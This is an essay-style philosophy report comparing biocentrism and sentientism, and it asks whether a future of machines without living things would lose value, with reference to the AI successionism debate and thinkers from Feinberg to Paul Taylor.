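# Biocentric ethics and the value lost in a future of machines without life

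## A future with machines and no living things

Biocentric ethics is a family of views on which every living organism, from people and dogs to oaks, mosses and bacteria, matters morally for its own sake, whether or not it feels anything. These views belong to environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the moral relationship between human beings and the rest of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) dates the growth of that discipline to the 1960s and 1970s, when its writers were concerned with damage to living nature. Artificial intelligence has since raised the possibility of a future in which machines carry on civilization and nothing is alive, a case those writers did not plan for.

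People who discuss a future with machines and no living things usually ask whether the machines would be conscious. If the machines were conscious, many of these people would accept that future, and some would welcome it. Biocentrists believe that the loss of all living things would remove value from the world whatever the machines feel. It is worth examining whether they are right and how much weight the claim deserves.

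### Value, standing and a good of one's own

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) contrasts this with instrumental value, which a thing has for advancing something else of value. A bus ticket has instrumental value because it lets someone take the bus. The pleasure of seeing a friend at the end of the ride is a common candidate for intrinsic value. Other candidates in the paper's survey include life, species, ecosystems, diversity and beauty, each in a natural and an artificial version.

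Moral standing, also called moral status or moral considerability, is narrower. A being has it if others must consider its good for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has standing if there is some reason to avoid its suffering on its own account, regardless of what follows for anyone else. The encyclopedia reports that Kant suggested cruelty to a dog might harden a person toward other humans. On that view, kicking a dog is wrong only because of its effect on people, and the dog has no standing. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo, 2022) compares a person with a painting. There may be a duty not to destroy either, but people don't protect a painting for its own benefit.

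A being has a good of its own if things can go well or badly for it, whether or not it minds. A tree does better when it is watered in a drought, for example, and we don't have to assume that it enjoys the water. Paul Taylor, the philosopher who gave biocentrism its best-known form in the 1980s, called each organism a "teleological center of life", meaning roughly that its activity aims at its own survival and growth. On his account, which Peped's *Extract 1* (2011) summarizes, people can enhance or damage the good of an organism that has no consciousness.

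Having a good of one's own does not by itself establish moral standing. *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, sets three conditions for standing: the being has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations rest on the being's own interests. Someone who poisons a neighbor's tree breaks an obligation about the tree, but most people would say that the obligation rests on the neighbor's interests. If so, the tree fails the third condition and has no standing, even if it has a good of its own. Cars and paintings fail the first condition because they have no interests.

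Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and sentientism is the view that only sentient beings matter morally for their own sake. For a sentientist, the kicked dog matters for its own sake, while the thirsty tree matters only because animals and people use it or care about it. Animal Ethics, an organization that defends sentientism, goes further and holds that only sentient beings can be harmed or benefited, which implies that a tree has no good of its own. A more cautious sentientist could grant that water is good for the tree but deny that this gives anyone a moral reason to supply it. To answer Animal Ethics, a biocentrist has to show that a tree can fare well or badly, and to answer the cautious sentientist, that how it fares matters morally.

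Biocentrists hold that every living thing counts morally. Paul Taylor also thought that all organisms, humans included, have equal inherent worth, a position called biocentric egalitarianism, but a biocentrist can reject that and let a dog count for more than a dandelion. According to *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, a set of university teaching notes, he gave moral standing to organisms but not to forests or species because only individuals are alive. Ecocentrists disagree, holding that species, ecosystems or natural processes also matter for their own sake. If engineers drained a marsh after moving every frog and reed into well-kept tanks, a biocentrist of Taylor's kind might find little to regret, whereas an ecocentrist would say that the marsh itself was gone.

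### Lifeless worlds and worlds without experience

In everyday speech, a "dead" world is one where nothing grows and nobody feels anything. These are separate conditions, because a world can lack life, experience, or both. Five imagined futures cover the possibilities.

| | Something has experiences | Nothing has experiences |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisms exist** | Wild world | Machine world with plants |
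| **No organisms exist** | Conscious machine world | Unconscious machine world; barren world |

The *barren world* has rock, gas and dust but no machines or life. In the *unconscious machine world*, machines mine, build, calculate and repair one another, perhaps across many star systems, but they have no experiences and there are no organisms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a society much like it. The *machine world with plants* has the same unconscious machines alongside plants, fungi and microbes, and nothing in it has experiences. In the *conscious machine world*, the machines have good experiences and there are no organisms. The *wild world* has a full biosphere, including sentient animals, but no humans or machines.

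The barren world and the unconscious machine world share a cell because the grid leaves out machines. Comparing them shows whether a person thinks machine activity adds any value apart from life and feeling. Someone who thinks the machine world is better must be valuing knowledge, order, achievement or something similar, and should keep this separate from any concern for life.

The decisive comparison is between the unconscious machine world and the machine world with plants, because they differ in life but not in experience. A consistent sentientist finds nothing in either world that matters for its own sake, and so has no reason of that kind to prefer one to the other. A biocentrist finds countless beings with moral standing in the world with plants and none in the other. Anyone who thinks the plants make that world better therefore places some value on life, or on something that comes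 with it, that does not depend on feeling.

Two other pairs differ in more than one respect, which makes the question harder to answer. Most people would probably prefer the wild world to the unconscious machine world, but the wild world has both life and feeling, so the preference doesn't show whether they value life, feeling or both. The wild world and the conscious machine world differ in life, in machines, and in the kind and quality of the experiences they contain. That comparison matters a great deal for practical judgment because it sets life against happiness, but it is premature if nobody has yet shown that life without feeling has any value. The conscious and unconscious machine worlds differ only in experience, and a biocentrist who thinks neither is better holds a very austere view.

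The decisive pair of worlds works only under some restrictions. The machines must not need the plants for fuel, materials or air, or the plants would have instrumental value. Nobody can be present to enjoy the forests, which is already ensured because neither world contains experience. The plants must have no prospect of evolving into animals that feel, or a sentientist could prefer the world with plants for the sake of its future inhabitants. The two worlds must also share a history up to the point where one has plants and the other does not. Living things must not have been massacred in only one of them, because destroying living things may be wrong for reasons unrelated to how good the resulting world is.

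The pair still does not distinguish biocentrism from ecocentrism, because a planet of forests contains ecosystems as well as organisms. The two views would differ if each plant grew alone in a sealed container. Taylor's reasons would apply to each plant, but most of what an ecocentrist values would be missing.

The pair also depends on the assumption that plants, fungi and microbes feel nothing, which not everyone accepts. Owe and colleagues cite research that considers sentience or intelligence in plants, and even in single-celled organisms. If plants are sentient, the machine world with plants belongs in the other column of the grid, and a sentientist could prefer it without abandoning sentientism. This report keeps the assumption for now so that life and feeling can be considered separately. It later examines both the assumption and the claim that machines would themselves be a new form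 of life, which would make the phrase "machine world without life" a contradiction.

### The dispute over AI successors

Until recently, only philosophers and novelists had much reason to compare futures like these. Some people close to the AI industry now argue that machines should inherit the world. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organized at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that humans would want it to replace them. Samuel calls the participants' outlook AI successionism, though some of them preferred other labels and hoped to merge with machines instead. One researcher from a major AI company told her that he could accept human extinction, because AI systems learn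 from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

A symposium of the same name in San Francisco had about 100 guests, according to a report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. The idea is older than these meetings. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism for preferring humans to digital minds. In 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes that remark alongside a later one, in which Altman said that OpenAI wants to build tools and "not entities to replace" people.

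It is hard to say how many people hold the successionist view. Samuel thinks it is becoming highly influential, and she notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Several of the technologists she names have spoken favorably of faster AI development, which is very different from wanting humanity gone.

Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it at present, as a torch carries a flame. If machines could carry it further, and have forms of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he thinks humans should let them. Because every step of this argument concerns experience, it supports a future of conscious machines but not one of unconscious machines. Forests and microbes play no part in it, except perhaps as part of the history that produced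 humanity. Faggella wants a successor that people would trust to settle "the future path of life itself", but because that phrase has to cover a future with no organisms, "life" can only mean whatever comes next.

Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This humanist objection doesn't help a biocentrist. If things can be valuable only to someone, a planet of unfeeling plants has no value, unless a plant can be a "someone" in the relevant sense.

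Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes two possible futures. In the first, robots and cyborgs with recognizable hopes settle the galaxy, make art, argue about philosophy and remember humans fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. In the second, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, and it has no art and no curiosity beyond what making paperclips requires. Alexander would find the first future basically fine and the second catastrophic. His main tests for a successor are whether it is conscious, whether it consists of distinct individuals, and whether it is interested in art, science and philosophy. He writes that a future without consciousness might be a total loss.

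Alexander's tests do not include living nature. The first story leaves open whether any whales or trees survive, and its verdict does not depend on whether they do. A biocentrist would want to know before calling that future fine. Alexander would still have one reservation even if a successor passed every test. If an advanced alien fleet came to kill humanity and take the Earth, he would want humans to fight back, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. This objection to taking the world by force would not apply if humans died out peacefully, even if the forests disappeared too.

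### Attachment to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery rejects successionism on other grounds in her post *Why I am not a successionist*. She writes that her opponents keep asking why she defines value so that it requires biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify but says that she does not rely on one. Instead, she prefers her own kind, and this preference is rooted in biology, like her preference for her family. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

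The objection is strong against anyone who tells people that they must welcome their own replacement. The person who makes it is defending biological beings against machines, but her examples show that the objection is not biocentric. She accepts the slow change from chimpanzees to humans, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She then imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She regards this as replacement and finds it unacceptable. Llamas are as alive as chimpanzees, and nothing in the story harms the rest of the biosphere, so the problem is that the chimpanzees have no descendants.

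She also considers the reverse case, in which a computer runs a perfectly faithful simulation of her family, and generations live and evolve inside it before their descendants come out to repopulate the world. She says this might be fine, provided that the simulated lives were equally real. Ancestry is her concern in both cases, since she rejects living successors who are unrelated but might accept a line of descent that passes for a long time through beings without living bodies.

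Someone might count everything descended from the first cells on Earth as kin. Mosses would then be very distant cousins, and attachment to kin would favor the machine world with plants. A biocentrist would also favor that world, but for a different reason. Panickssery says in the discussion under her post that it would be odd to ask other people to prefer her family to theirs. Attachment to Earth's living things is partial in the same way. It would give a visitor from another planet no reason to care about moss, and humans no reason to care about whatever grows on the visitor's planet. A biocentrist thinks both have such a reason, because moss and its alien counterpart each have a good of their own.

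## What sentientism says about a world without experience

Sentientists deny that anyone has a reason to care about moss or trees for their own sake. Their usual argument has three premises.

1. A being has moral standing only if it has interests.
2. A being has interests only if things can matter to it.
3. Things can matter to a being only if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it.

It follows that only sentient beings have moral standing. A biocentrist normally rejects the claim that a being has interests only if things matter to it, since a tree needs water whether or not anything matters to it. Someone who wants to allow that unconscious machines have moral standing can keep that claim and deny that things matter only to beings with experience.

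### Feinberg and Singer on plants

The link between moral standing and interests owes much to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) argued that only beings with interests can have rights. Having rights is a narrower matter than having moral standing, but his reasons apply to both. Others must be able to represent a right holder, as a lawyer represents a small child, and nobody can represent a being that has no interests. A right holder must also be able to benefit in its own person, and a being without interests has no "sake" for anyone to act for. The Taj Mahal, for example, has no welfare of its own, so its custodians maintain it for the sake of a nation's pride and art lovers' pleasure.

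Feinberg admitted that trees, unlike buildings, grow according to their own nature, but he denied that they have interests. He thought that interests consist of desires and aims, and that a desire requires something like belief. An animal that wants one thing in order to get another must believe, or at least expect, that the first will bring about the second. Since trees have no beliefs, he concluded that they have no desires and therefore no interests.

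Feinberg then had to explain why people say that plants have needs and flourish. "It needs oil" can mean that a car won't run without oil, or that going without oil would be bad for the car. He thought that only the first meaning applies to cars, and that trees need water only in the same sense. He also pointed out that gardeners pinch off dead flowers before the seeds form, so that the bush keeps blooming. They call the bush flourishing although they have frustrated its tendency to seed, so he concluded that the interest being served is the gardener's.

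Feinberg's gardening example proves less than he wanted. A botanist could say that the gardener keeps the same bush from seeding for her own pleasure, and that description makes sense only if there is some standard for how the bush is doing apart from what she wants. Feinberg conceded in a footnote that people say weeds flourish even when this suits nobody, but he explained this as irony or metaphor. He also wrote that human interests assign plants their functions. This can't be true in a world without humans, where roots would still take up water.

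His argument from belief is stronger because it doesn't depend on any of this, but it also has a gap. When he explained why the Taj Mahal has no interests, he listed the kinds of striving it lacks, starting with conscious wishes and ending with "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". Trees have these last three. A biocentrist can therefore accept his account of why buildings have no interests but reject his further claim that having interests requires beliefs.

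In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer gives a shorter argument aimed directly at biocentrists. Albert Schweitzer, who preached reverence for all life, wrote of a will to live in every living thing, and Paul Taylor wrote that each one pursues its own good. Singer objects that they use metaphors and then argue as if the metaphors were literally true. He argues that plants are not conscious and cannot act intentionally, so one might just as well say that a river strives to reach the sea, or that the good of a guided missile is to blow itself up along with its target. He adds that plants, rivers and missiles can all be explained in purely physical terms, and that without consciousness there is no good reason to respect the processes in a tree more than those in a stalactite.

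The river comparison is easier to resist, since a diverted river does not adjust to return to its old bed. A missile does adjust when its target moves, much as a seedling bends toward the light. Anyone who thinks the seedling has a good of its own and the missile doesn't must find a difference beyond goal-directed behavior. The point about physical explanation is weaker. Many scientists expect a physical explanation of a dog's brain too, and Singer would not respect dogs any less if they found one. The argument therefore depends entirely on the absence of consciousness, and whether consciousness is necessary is the question in dispute.

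In a remark that Sagoff quotes in *Animal Liberation & Env Ethics*, Singer says more carefully that only a being with subjective experiences can have interests "in the full sense". A tree could then have some lesser kind of interest, so Singer needs a reason why that kind doesn't count. Ladak (2023) offers one in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*. Ladak counts anything that affects how well things go for an entity as an interest, so a plant has an interest in sunlight. Ladak then asks why anyone should weigh an entity's interests for its own sake if they don't matter to the entity itself.

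This is probably the best version of the sentientist case, because sentientists can make it while accepting that water is good for trees. But it still rests on a rhetorical question. A biocentrist will answer that the benefit to the tree is reason enough, and neither side has a deeper premise that the other accepts. Both sides therefore use imagined cases, such as the last man argument, to test what people believe about life that nobody experiences.

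### The verdict on the five futures

The argument from interests is about individuals, so ranking whole worlds requires a further assumption. One such assumption is that a world's value depends only on how well things go for the beings in it that have moral standing. The barren world, the unconscious machine world and the machine world with plants then tie at zero, because none contains sentient beings. Nothing good or bad happens to anyone in these worlds, so a sentientist needn't find them horrible, and each is better than a world of unrelieved misery.

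The tie is still hard to accept, because the machines may have proved thousands of theorems and travelled between galaxies. On the assumption just made, bringing about one of these worlds instead of another would not be worth giving up a moment of mild pleasure. A sentientist can avoid this result by dropping the assumption and holding that knowledge or beauty has value even when nobody is there to enjoy it. Even then, the reason to prefer the forests would have nothing to do with the good of the trees.

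The conscious machine world has positive value because its machines have good experiences, and it may be better than the present. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that human biology limits how long people live and how much joy they feel, and that these limits may loosen for conscious machines. How much better such a world would be depends on how many machines there are, how good their lives are, and whether adding happy lives improves a world at all. A sentientist can still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring that world about. The value of the wild world depends on the balance of enjoyment and suffering among its animals, so a sentientist who thinks suffering predominates there has to rank it below bare rock.

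The best-known picture of a world with zero value under sentientism is the "Disneyland with no children" in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a technologically advanced society with economic miracles and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today. There would be "nobody there to benefit", because the society would contain no being that is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance.

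Bostrom describes a society whose wealth and machinery may keep growing but have no beneficiaries. The society would be just as uninhabited if no one had ever lived in it, so his description does not require anyone to have died. It also does not mention the loss of living nature. For a sentientist, it fits both the unconscious machine world and the machine world with plants, because sentientists do not count plants as beneficiaries. A biocentrist can accept the whole description but would call only the unconscious machine world uninhabited.

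### Welfare without experience

Whether a plant or an unconscious machine can be a beneficiary depends on what welfare is. Dunnington's *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of the philosopher John Basl's 2019 book of the same name, describes the three kinds of welfare theory that Basl distinguishes. They can be compared using the case of a woman who never finds out that her friends secretly despise her.

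- On *mind-only* theories, such as hedonism, her welfare depends entirely on her conscious states. The deceit costs her nothing as long as she enjoys their company.
- On *mind-world* theories, her welfare depends on how her mind and the world fit together. If she wants real friends she is badly off, because her desire is unfulfilled even though she believes otherwise.
- On *world-only* theories, also called objective list theories, some things are good for her whatever she feels or wants. Real friendship may be one of them, as Aristotle thought.

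On a mind-only theory, or a mind-world theory as Basl defines it, a being with no conscious states has no welfare. If either theory is correct, the biocentrist's usual argument fails. On a world-only theory, facts that have nothing to do with a mind can make a being's life go well, so sound roots and ripe seeds can count toward a tree's welfare as friendship does toward a person's. Basl thinks there are good reasons to prefer a world-only theory and believes that plants have a welfare, but he still rejects biocentrism. His account of plant welfare implies that corkscrews and computers have a welfare too. Since he doesn't think anyone owes corkscrews moral consideration, he concludes that having a welfare is not enough for moral status.

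The example of the false friends also has a gap, because the woman in it is conscious. Her case shows at most that part of a conscious being's welfare can lie outside its awareness. It doesn't show that a being with no awareness can have any welfare. A world-only theorist could hold that many things are good for a sentient being, including things it never notices, but that nothing is good for a being that isn't sentient. According to Ladak, the philosopher Oscar Horta has suggested that all plausible interpretations of hedonism, preference theories and objective list theories may require sentience. But limiting welfare to sentient beings needs a defense, and the obvious one is that nothing can be good for a being that has no point of view. That defense relies on the claim that a being has interests only if things matter to it, which a biocentrist has already rejected.

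Feinberg thought a person could be harmed without feeling it. If strangers in a distant part of the country believe a libel about someone, he argued, it injures her even if she never hears of it, because she has an interest in her good name as well as in not having her feelings hurt. His test for having interests requires desires and beliefs, which don't obviously depend on pleasure or pain. He probably assumed that believing involves some kind of awareness. But if a machine could have beliefs and desires without experience, it might pass his test, while a tree would still fail.

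### Unconscious agents with goals

Several philosophers now take that possibility seriously, including Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, who explained his reasoning in a December 2025 interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin. A being with real desires can have them fulfilled or frustrated, so it can arguably be better or worse off, and may therefore matter morally. Mogensen argues that desire may not require subjective experience. The weak point, as he recognizes, is that the relevant kind of desire may depend on positive or negative emotions. He sees some reason to believe that a being could have emotions without being conscious, but he thinks current language models probably lack the relevant ones, so his argument is about machines that might exist one day.

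Mogensen also considers whether autonomy could give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare. An autonomous being directs its life by rational reflection, which many philosophers explain as having desires about one's own desires, as when someone on a diet wants not to want cake. Others might have a duty not to interfere with such a being even if nothing could benefit or harm it, in which case the premise that moral standing requires interests would be false. But Mogensen suspects that autonomy requires consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need justification, which may come from conscious experience. If he is right, unconscious machines cannot have moral standing through autonomy.

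Older arguments for the same conclusion rely on imagined cases, and Ladak reviews several. Shelly Kagan imagines an alien civilization of robots with complex aims and plans but no consciousness. A scientist from Earth captures one to dissect it, and its mother begs for its release. Kagan thinks dissecting it would be morally horrendous because the robots are agents. Ladak replies that the mother's emotional pleading makes it hard to tell what readers are reacting to. If the story left out the mother, and the scientist knew only that some of the robot's plans would go unfinished, readers would probably be much less horrified.

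Erica Neely argues that stepping on the foot of a person who cannot feel pain can still harm them, because it goes against a desire. She thinks that frustrating a machine's desires could harm it in the same way. However, the person in her example is conscious, so the example shows only that harm need not involve pain, which few sentientists deny. It leaves open whether frustrated desires can harm something that has no experience.

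David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have intellectual and moral desires but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen shares his intuition that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. This is a serious problem for strict sentientism, which denies Vulcans moral standing because nothing ever feels good or bad to them. A sentientist could revise the view so that moral standing requires being conscious and caring about something. Vulcans would then have moral standing, and a world of unconscious machines would still have no value.

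Chalmers's other case supports that retreat. A runaway train will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", beings that function and behave exactly like humans but have no consciousness. He thinks the zombies should clearly die, and most people in his informal polls agree. He is less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. That choice would be easy if unconscious agents counted for nothing, so his hesitation is some evidence that people give them a little weight when there are enough of them.

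Sentientists have replies to all this. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum argue that an interest is morally relevant only if things can go better or worse from the being's own point of view, and that this requires sentience. Kestutis Mosakas argues that rationality and a complex mental life presuppose consciousness, so an unconscious machine could only behave as if it had them. The guided missile has a target and corrects its errors. If calling this a desire is a metaphor, someone who believes in unconscious desires has to explain how more elaborate planning would make the description literal.

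The best answer is close to Feinberg's account of desire. A system may have a desire in the ordinary sense if it represents both how things are and how it wants them to be, and uses one representation to bring about the other. A simple missile does nothing so sophisticated. Ladak finds it unclear whether anything would matter to such a system, but concludes that there is a strong case for giving moral standing to unconscious machines whose preferences and goals are complex enough. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, cite philosophers who think consciousness is sufficient for moral status, others who think it is necessary, and others who think it is neither, and they call the debates "far from settled."

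If the defenders of unconscious agents are right, the unconscious machine world would contain a great deal of value, because huge numbers of machines would be carrying out their plans successfully. It would be far better than the barren world. It would also still be just as good as the machine world with plants, which a biocentrist wants to rank higher, because the plants add no beliefs, emotions or desires about desires.

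Weaker requirements for moral standing might include plants. Kagan thinks that even minimal agency is enough, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Jeff Sebo takes seriously the possibility that microbes are sentient or agents. But Kagan uses "agency" to mean acting on preferences and plans, and showing that moss does this would take a further argument. Ladak grants that one could describe plants as having preferences and goals, yet excludes them because they are unlikely to be subjects to whom anything matters. A biocentrist may welcome the case for unconscious agents because it weakens sentientism, but if that case succeeds, it will also make a future of machines without living things easier to accept.

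### AI successors as an insurance policy

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça came close to recommending such successors in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They consider human extinction tragic and do not want machines to replace a humanity that could survive. Their idea is that people would prepare AI successors as insurance, in case runaway climate change or a highly lethal pandemic wiped humanity out. They seem to allow that these successors might not be conscious. Walter Glannon, Alexandre Erler and other philosophers published commentaries on the paper.

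Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) asks how valuable the world after extinction would be. It considers whether a person could survive as an unconscious machine. This would be possible if a person survives as long as enough memories, beliefs and desires carry over, and if these can exist without experience. Surviving in this form might even be good for the person, if knowledge, achievement and fulfilled desires are good for people apart from how they feel. Erler finds this coherent but not fully persuasive. He thinks few people would choose to extend their lives if they had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of everything they did, even if they acquired encyclopedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at chess.

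Erler has the same doubt about successors that don't continue the existence of any person. He imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. Each system advances its own field of science or culture, but no conscious observer is there to notice. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

The sleepwalker case is good evidence against the value of unfelt achievement, because the alternative to the extra years is death, and people who refuse them apparently think they would lose little by dying. It also counts somewhat against biocentrism. A sleepwalker is alive, so these people are refusing years of healthy organic life. If they think those years would have no value for them, they may struggle to explain why the life of a moss matters. A biocentrist can answer that Erler asks what people want for themselves,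 and that an organism's good doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

Sentientists object to the insurance policy more bluntly, arguing that successors without sentience could have only instrumental value, as a vaccine factory does for people who need vaccines. But the policy takes effect when the last human has died, so the machines would be useful to nobody unless they looked after surviving animals or found some way to bring people back. Erler suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI, since a world of conscious successors with humanity's better qualities would have a much stronger claim to be valuable.

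The proposal looks different to a biocentrist because of the disasters it is meant to insure against. A pandemic that killed every human being would leave most other organisms alive, perhaps alongside some machines. On a biocentric view, most of the beings that matter for their own sake would therefore survive, whether or not anyone had prepared successors.

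## Choosing an account of why living things matter

A homeowner is about to scrape a cushion of moss off her garden wall because she dislikes how it looks. The moss does the wall no harm, no animal lives in it, and nobody else will notice it has gone. A sentientist thinks only her preference matters here. Biocentrists think the moss itself gives her some reason to leave it alone. They disagree about what that reason is, and the disagreement affects what they can say about a world of machines.

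### The will to live

Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and physician, set out his ethic of reverence for life in the 1920s. He started from what he took to be the most immediate fact of his consciousness, that he was a living being who wanted to live, surrounded by other living beings that wanted the same. He thought that anyone who grasped this would feel bound to treat every other will to live with the reverence they gave their own. On his view, it is good to preserve and further life, and evil to destroy or hinder it.

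Schweitzer knew that nobody can live without destroying other organisms, so he accepted that a farmer may mow a whole meadow to feed his cows. But he thought the same farmer does wrong if he idly knocks the head off one flower on the way home, because nothing forces him to. The homeowner is in the same position as the farmer with the flower. In the world of unconscious machines, Schweitzer would miss the will to live, in the moss as much as in people.

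Schweitzer's argument moves too quickly from his own case to that of moss. He knows his will to live from the inside, which is why it seems to him to deserve reverence. If "will" means a felt wish, there is little reason to think that moss has one. If it means only a tendency to keep growing, moss has it, but the comparison with his own case is much weaker. The American philosopher William Frankena asked why he shouldn't tear a leaf from a tree if the tree feels nothing, and saw no more reason to respect the leaf's position than that of a stone in his driveway. To answer Frankena, a biocentrist needs an argument that does not depend on finding a will in the tree.

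### Being alive as the condition of moral standing

Kenneth Goodpaster offered such an argument in *On Being Morally Considerable*, a 1978 article that Attfield (2008) reprinted in *The Ethics of the Environment*. Goodpaster agreed with Frankena and Singer that sentience is enough for moral standing, but he found no good argument in their work that it is necessary. He therefore turned to Feinberg, whose argument about rights he considered the best defense of that claim.

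Feinberg argued that only beings with interests can be represented or benefited. Goodpaster replied that this is true if having interests means having a well-being that can be protected. Stones have no well-being, but plants do, since they can thrive or wither. Feinberg excluded plants by also requiring desires and aims, but representing or benefiting something doesn't seem to require that it have any. If a town plans to pave the ground around a tree, someone can object on the tree's behalf that it needs sun and water, and people will understand the objection. Goodpaster concluded that Feinberg's principle either covers everything alive or arbitrarily requires a psychology.

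He also does not think that the needs of plants are especially hard to discover. He quotes Christopher Stone, a law professor who argued that trees should have legal standing. Stone could tell from dry blades and bald spots that his lawn needed water, and he was surer of this than the Attorney General could be that the United States wanted to appeal a court ruling.

Goodpaster also suggested that sentience exists because animals that feel pain and pleasure are better at anticipating and avoiding threats to their lives. These feelings may therefore be secondary to the life they protect. He quotes a comparison of pleasure to the applause for a job well done rather than the job itself. This is weak evidence about value, and Goodpaster himself said that it proved nothing. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped genes spread, but it doesn't follow that the spread of genes is what matters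 about love.

Goodpaster's explanation of why sentientism seems so natural is more useful. If pleasure is the only good anyone can ultimately give, then only beings that can feel pleasure can benefit. A reader who thinks health is good for people apart from how it feels has less reason to limit moral concern to sentient beings. Goodpaster said that sentientism and this view of pleasure don't entail each other.

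Kenneth Goodpaster distinguished a being's moral standing from its "moral significance", which is how much it counts, and he did not claim that moss matters as much as a person. When critics complained that "life" is too vague to be a criterion, he answered that "rationality" and "sentience" are no more precise. He also quoted a definition of a living system as one that uses metabolism to keep itself highly ordered and feedback to stay in balance with its environment. The whole biosphere might fit that definition, and if it did, he was willing to give it moral standing.

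On Goodpaster's account, the unconscious machine world lacks beings that can be benefited, assuming its machines can't be. The homeowner has to give the moss some weight, though perhaps not much. Goodpaster spends most of his article showing that Feinberg and the others had not established that sentience is necessary for moral consideration. His positive case is that morality is largely about doing good and avoiding harm, and that the moss can be benefited or harmed. Frankena could accept that the moss can be harmed and still ask why he should care.

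### From a good of its own to inherent worth

In his 1981 essay, published in Spanish as *La ética del respeto a la naturaleza* (Taylor, 2005), Paul Taylor separates the claim that an organism has a good of its own from the claim that it has inherent worth.

Taylor took an organism's good to be the full development of its biological powers. An organism achieves this to the extent that it is strong, healthy and able to cope with its surroundings through the normal life stages of its species. He wrote that populations and communities of organisms also have a good, but he defined it in terms of the average good of their members, so the good of individuals remains basic. He left open whether self-regulating machines have a good of their own.

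Biocentrists often explain the idea of a teleological center of life by the functions of an organism's parts, as Moosavi describes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. The function of roots is to absorb water and nutrients, and the function of a fungus's spores is to start new individuals. Watering a tree is good for it because water lets its parts function, and acid is bad for a fungus because it stops its parts from functioning. These judgments don't depend on what any gardener wants.

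Inherent worth requires two further principles. Under Taylor's principle of moral consideration, every moral agent must give some weight to an organism's good whenever their conduct affects it. Under his principle of intrinsic value, realizing that good is valuable in itself, so agents should preserve or promote it for the organism's own sake. Saying that the moss has inherent worth means that both principles apply to it.

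Taylor admitted that neither principle follows from the fact that the moss has a good of its own. Someone can say without contradiction that scraping harms the moss and that the harm doesn't matter. He also denied that inherent worth is a hidden property that a scientist might detect. Moosavi likewise treats having a good of one's own as at best a necessary condition for moral standing. A biologist may know exactly what makes a malaria parasite thrive without seeing that as a reason to help it. The step from having a good of one's own to mattering morally is the weakest in biocentrism, and showing that plants can be harmed is not enough to justify it.

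### The biocentric outlook

Taylor addressed the gap by asking what attitude a person should take toward wild living things, and he called the right one respect for nature. Someone with this attitude aims to protect the good of wild organisms for its own sake, treats doing so as a duty unless a stronger duty conflicts with it, and is glad when those organisms do well and sorry when they do badly. Taylor distinguished respect from love of nature, which depends on a person's temperament. A person can respect people they don't love, and can likewise respect moss without finding it interesting.

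Since Taylor thought that this attitude was ultimate, he could not derive it from a deeper moral principle. He could only describe a set of beliefs about the world that make it fitting. He called these beliefs the biocentric outlook:

1. Humans are members of the Earth's community of life on the same terms as all its other members.
2. Natural ecosystems are webs in which each organism's sound functioning depends on that of others.
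3. Each organism is a teleological center of life that pursues its own good in its own way.
4. Humans are not by nature superior to other species.

Taylor supported the belief about membership by pointing to common descent and to biological needs that humans share with every other organism. He also stressed how recently humans arrived. If a football field represented the 600 million years he gave for the history of algae, our species would occupy the last 15 centimeters.

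Taylor spends more of his essay on the denial of human superiority than on any other belief. People who call humans superior might mean that humans have greater merits, such as reasoning better. Taylor answered that cheetahs run faster than humans, and that using reasoning as the measure judges other species by what is valuable in a human life. People might also mean that humans have greater worth whatever their merits. Taylor compared this to the old belief that aristocrats were worth more than commoners by birth, and dismissed it as a prejudice in our own favor. Lombardi (1983), in *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, replied that differences in capacities can justify different levels of inherent worth.

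*Species Equality and Moral Theory* reconstructs Taylor as arguing that someone who accepts the beliefs about membership, interdependence and teleological centers will find it unreasonable to believe in human superiority. He then concluded that every species deserves equal concern, but insisted that the argument was not meant to be deductively valid.

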